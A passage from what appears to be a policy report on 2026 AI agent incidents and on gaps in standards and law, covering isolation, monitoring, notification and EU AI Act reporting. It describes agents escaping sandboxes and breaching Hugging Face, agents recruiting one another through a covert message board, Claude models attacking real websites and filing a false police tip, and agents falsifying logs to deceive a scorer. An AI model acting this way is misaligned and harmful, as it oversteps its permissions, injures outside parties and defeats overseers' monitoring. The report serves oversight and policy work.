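| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach without knowing whose agents caused it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
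| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the July failure did not know what the team had seen in May. The warning got lost between departments of a single company, much as warnings get lost between standards bodies.

### Claude on other people's websites

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. But the instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned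 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In October Anthropic reported a second group of cases, which it considered less severe. Claude's behaviour included exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms it should not have, and getting around restrictions on public data (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that these cases came from internal use as well as tests. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

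Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The police marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

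### Keeping a test closed

General security standards already cover part of the first duty, isolating the test. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for dividing networks into zones and for keeping test environments apart from live ones. However, its requirements concern risks to an organization's own information, so a laboratory could apply it conscientiously and still give little thought to the risks its tests pose to other people's servers.

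The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, comes closer. Its security annex counts sabotage by a model as a kind of insider threat and lists sandboxes among the protections. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A clause that only requires a sandbox would not have stopped them. OpenAI now says that compromising one service must not be enough to open a route to the internet. A standard could include that rule, and a tester could check it by deliberately breaking into the service.

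Anthropic's problem arose from assumed ownership within one contract. Hospitals and device manufacturers face the same question of ownership when they connect a scanner, and IEC 80001-1 proposes that they use written responsibility agreements. A similar agreement between a laboratory and its testing partner would name who disconnects the test from the internet and who confirms the disconnection.

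### Agents that were meant to work alone

Most guidance on communication between agents assumes that they are meant to communicate. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its Top 10 for agents, but that entry is mostly about attackers who forge or read legitimate messages. At OpenAI the messages were genuine, and the problem was that the agents could send them at all. The list's entry on rogue agents fits better, but it describes a danger and offers advice that no company has to follow. The principles for agents that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry consortium, published in 2025 are also voluntary.

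The message board fits what security engineers call a "covert channel", a route that carries information although nobody designed it to. A service where one sandbox can leave a file and another can read it is a textbook example. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has long included an analysis to find such channels. But US agencies choose from three standard sets of NIST controls according to how sensitive a system is, and none of the sets includes this analysis, so an agency applies it only if it decides to. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of them.

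Study Group 17 also plans a technical report on agent behaviour, which will not set requirements.

Agents on a shared task often need a channel, so closing it is only part of this duty. The duty also covers how an agent responds when another agent asks it to misbehave. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent stopped because it realized the attack was unauthorized, then resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead. No standard describes how to test whether an agent will accept such an instruction.

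### Noticing, and being allowed to stop

OpenAI had a system that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. According to a later reconstruction, the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably somewhat overstates how early the alert would have come, since OpenAI had improved the monitor using hindsight.

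General standards call for monitoring but let each organization decide what to monitor. The European drafts on logging are more specific, but they support rules for high-risk systems on the market, and these were internal tests of general models. The logs are also less trustworthy than the drafters may have expected. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale and apparently to deceive the scorer. A useful logging rule would therefore have to require records that agents cannot edit.

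The alert of 27 June shows that detection also depends on someone having the authority to act. OpenAI has since written rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's different approach, a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Both are policies that the companies can change, and other developers with similar models need not have either.

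### Telling the organization on the other end

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and disclosed it four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's agents. The agents had also reached the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected in its incidents, but no standard set a deadline for notification for either company.

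The closest standards deal with flaws in software. ISO/IEC 29147, for example, explains how the maker of a product should receive and publish reports of a weakness. It suits the flaw in the package service, which OpenAI reported to the company that makes it, but it does not cover telling a company that another company's agent was in its servers for two days and what the agent copied.

The law mostly puts the duty to report on the victim. EU data protection law gives an organization 72 hours to report a breach of personal data it controls, so Hugging Face would have been responsible for reporting the stolen data, although OpenAI had the better record of what the agents did. Laws on AI incidents require reports to a public authority, which may not pass them on.

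This rule would be easy to write. Since 2022, an IETF specification, RFC 9116, has defined a file in which a website can name a contact for security reports. A standard could require a developer whose agent enters an outside system to write to that contact within a day or two, listing the times, the accounts involved and any data taken. In the Philadelphia case, this would have shortened only the delay after somebody at Anthropic noticed the tip.

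### Reporting to an authority

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since joined them, and New York will follow. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

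The table counts the deadlines from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. The New York and California deadlines both appear in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Last day for this incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such breaches | 25 July |
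| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | 23 July, had the law been in force (it starts on 1 January 2027) |

The deadlines are clear, but it is less clear whether the incident counted. The AI Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company that exposes limited private data might count as serious harm to property, or it might fall outside the definition.

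California's definition is narrower. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the deception provision could apply to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could answer, with support from the transcripts, that the agents were deceiving an automated scorer and not its staff. The state might reply that the scorer was one of the company's own controls.

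OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the EU reporting duty applied in this case but might not in future ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the incident to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery, which became known as the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

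Unlike the others, California's law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This lets the state learn about a model that is never released.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to sell was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore told journalists in October that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach.

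There are three arguments against applying the exemption. The weakest is that it does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The agents certainly acted on real systems, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product. A stronger argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that was not internal-only, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The third argument is that the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, a court can use a preamble to interpret an article but not to override it.

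The Commission has not accepted that the tests are out of reach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it first used its new powers, which took effect on 2 August, to demand information on security and copyright from leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Among other things, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

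Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales if it finds a breach. Stanciuc also reports that people close to the matter expect the argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

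If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same kind of gap as ISO 26262, which covered cars in series production but not the prototype Uber was testing on a public road. Both are written as if a product becomes dangerous to outsiders when a company starts selling it. Hacking laws do not obviously fill the gap, because they generally require that a person intended the break-in.

The table applies the three conditions for ownership to the five duties.

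| Duty | Remit | Active work | Means to get it adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a test | AI Office, if the exemption does not apply | Information requests, code of practice | Fines in the EU |
| Limiting contact between agents | Study Group 17, NIST | Planned report, proposed controls | None for private companies |
| Detecting and stopping | No outside body for internal tests, unless the Act applies | Each company's own rules | Only within that company |
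| Warning the organization affected | No body clearly has it | None evident | Voluntary practice |
| Reporting to an authority | AI Office, California, later New York | Laws and a reporting template | Fines, if the incident is serious enough |

Reporting has an owner, and isolation has one in Europe unless the companies' argument about research is accepted. Of the five risks, failure to warn the affected organization most clearly lacks an owner. It meets none of the three conditions, and a written rule would plainly help.

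### When one agent hires another

The incidents involved agents that went beyond their tasks. Other gaps appear when agents do exactly what their makers intended and pass work to other agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the AI Act and its draft standards apply to agents. The Act has no separate category for agents, so they count as AI systems like any other. Three of the paper's claims concern gaps in standards.

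ISO/IEC 42005, SC 42's guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society, has no method for agents that delegate to other agents. Suppose Maya's assistant gives her postcode to a travel company's booking agent so that it can arrange an airport transfer. The booking agent sends the postcode to a hotel's agent, which uses it to estimate what she can afford and quotes a higher price. The assistant's provider, the travel company and the hotel each assessed only their own system, so all three assessments could be sound and still miss that a postcode shared to arrange a transfer was used to raise the price of a room.

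The claim is fair, because this guidance is organized around one system and its intended uses. ISO and IEC published it in May 2025, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, so a correction could wait until 2030 unless SC 42 starts earlier. Meanwhile, a company could list the other agents its own agent may contact and what data each receives. This list would be close to the inventory of actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people that the paper recommends as a provider's basic task.

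The second claim is that ISO/IEC 42105, SC 42's guidance on human oversight, assumes a single system with clear boundaries. This makes oversight manageable, because one person can watch one system and stop it. But if Maya's provider stops her assistant, the hotel's agent keeps running under a different company's supervision. The assumption failed in another way in the case of the board at OpenAI, when an agent treated a message from another agent as permission. SC 42 was still drafting the guidance in 2025, when Google introduced the A2A protocol, so the committee had a chance to consider chains of agents and timing does not fully explain the omission.

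For high-risk systems in the EU, JTC 21's own draft on oversight, prEN 18229-1, will matter more than either ISO/IEC text. Nannini and colleagues expect its scope to include agents that work through many steps. They judged most of the drafts by their published scope because the texts were confidential.

The third claim concerns change during use. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Changes the provider planned for and documented do not count.

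An agent can change without anyone modifying it. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates its users invite to interview, and after eight months the notes lead it to rank people with career breaks lower. The provider planned for the agent to learn users' preferences, so it might call this an expected adaptation, while an authority might call it an unforeseen change that introduced discrimination. The change may also have been too gradual to date, leaving no distinct version to compare with the approved one.

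The position has improved slightly since the paper appeared in April. EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October, supports an article of the Act that requires procedures for managing modifications. Providers now have an approved way to organize the decision on whether a modification is substantial, but no test for making it. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, so the Commission owns this question and has the legal remit to address it.

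Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act still protects the public from these agents on paper, because a provider that cannot show compliance may not sell the system once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The risk is greater for agents that are not high-risk, such as a travel assistant, because those rules do not apply to them.

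OWASP's list for agents and other surveys of attacks appeared after prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, was written, and the January version did not reflect them. If the committee uses the shortened procedure, a later edition may have to add this material.

### What nobody can measure yet

Some engineers would reply that much of this is too early to standardize. A standard needs a test that two laboratories can repeat with the same result, and there is no accepted test for how readily a group of agents will start to cooperate against instructions. Evidence from the Hugging Face incident supports this. OpenAI later built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure during the same test, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A result that depends so strongly on the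 surrounding software is weak evidence about the model by itself. A standard that certified the model on the lower rate would have misled people about the setting in which it failed.

The public authorities are at a similar stage. The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most capable models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs. It would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would have to come before a good test, and three people could not complete them in six days.

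The objection is much weaker for the other duties. A tester can check whether a sandbox reaches the internet, whether an agent can edit its own log, and whether a developer wrote to an affected company within two days. None of these checks requires a theory of how agents behave, so waiting for a measure of cooperation between agents would delay rules that do not depend on it.

Liability law could cover some of the rest. A court can decide after an incident whether a developer took reasonable care, even if no test was agreed in advance, and the prospect of paying damages can influence companies that ignore voluntary guidance. But a claimant has to know that there was an incident and who caused it. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intrusion, but the company learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI said so. The Philadelphia police had filed as spam a witness statement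 that an AI had invented, and they would have had no reason to look at it again without Anthropic's notice.
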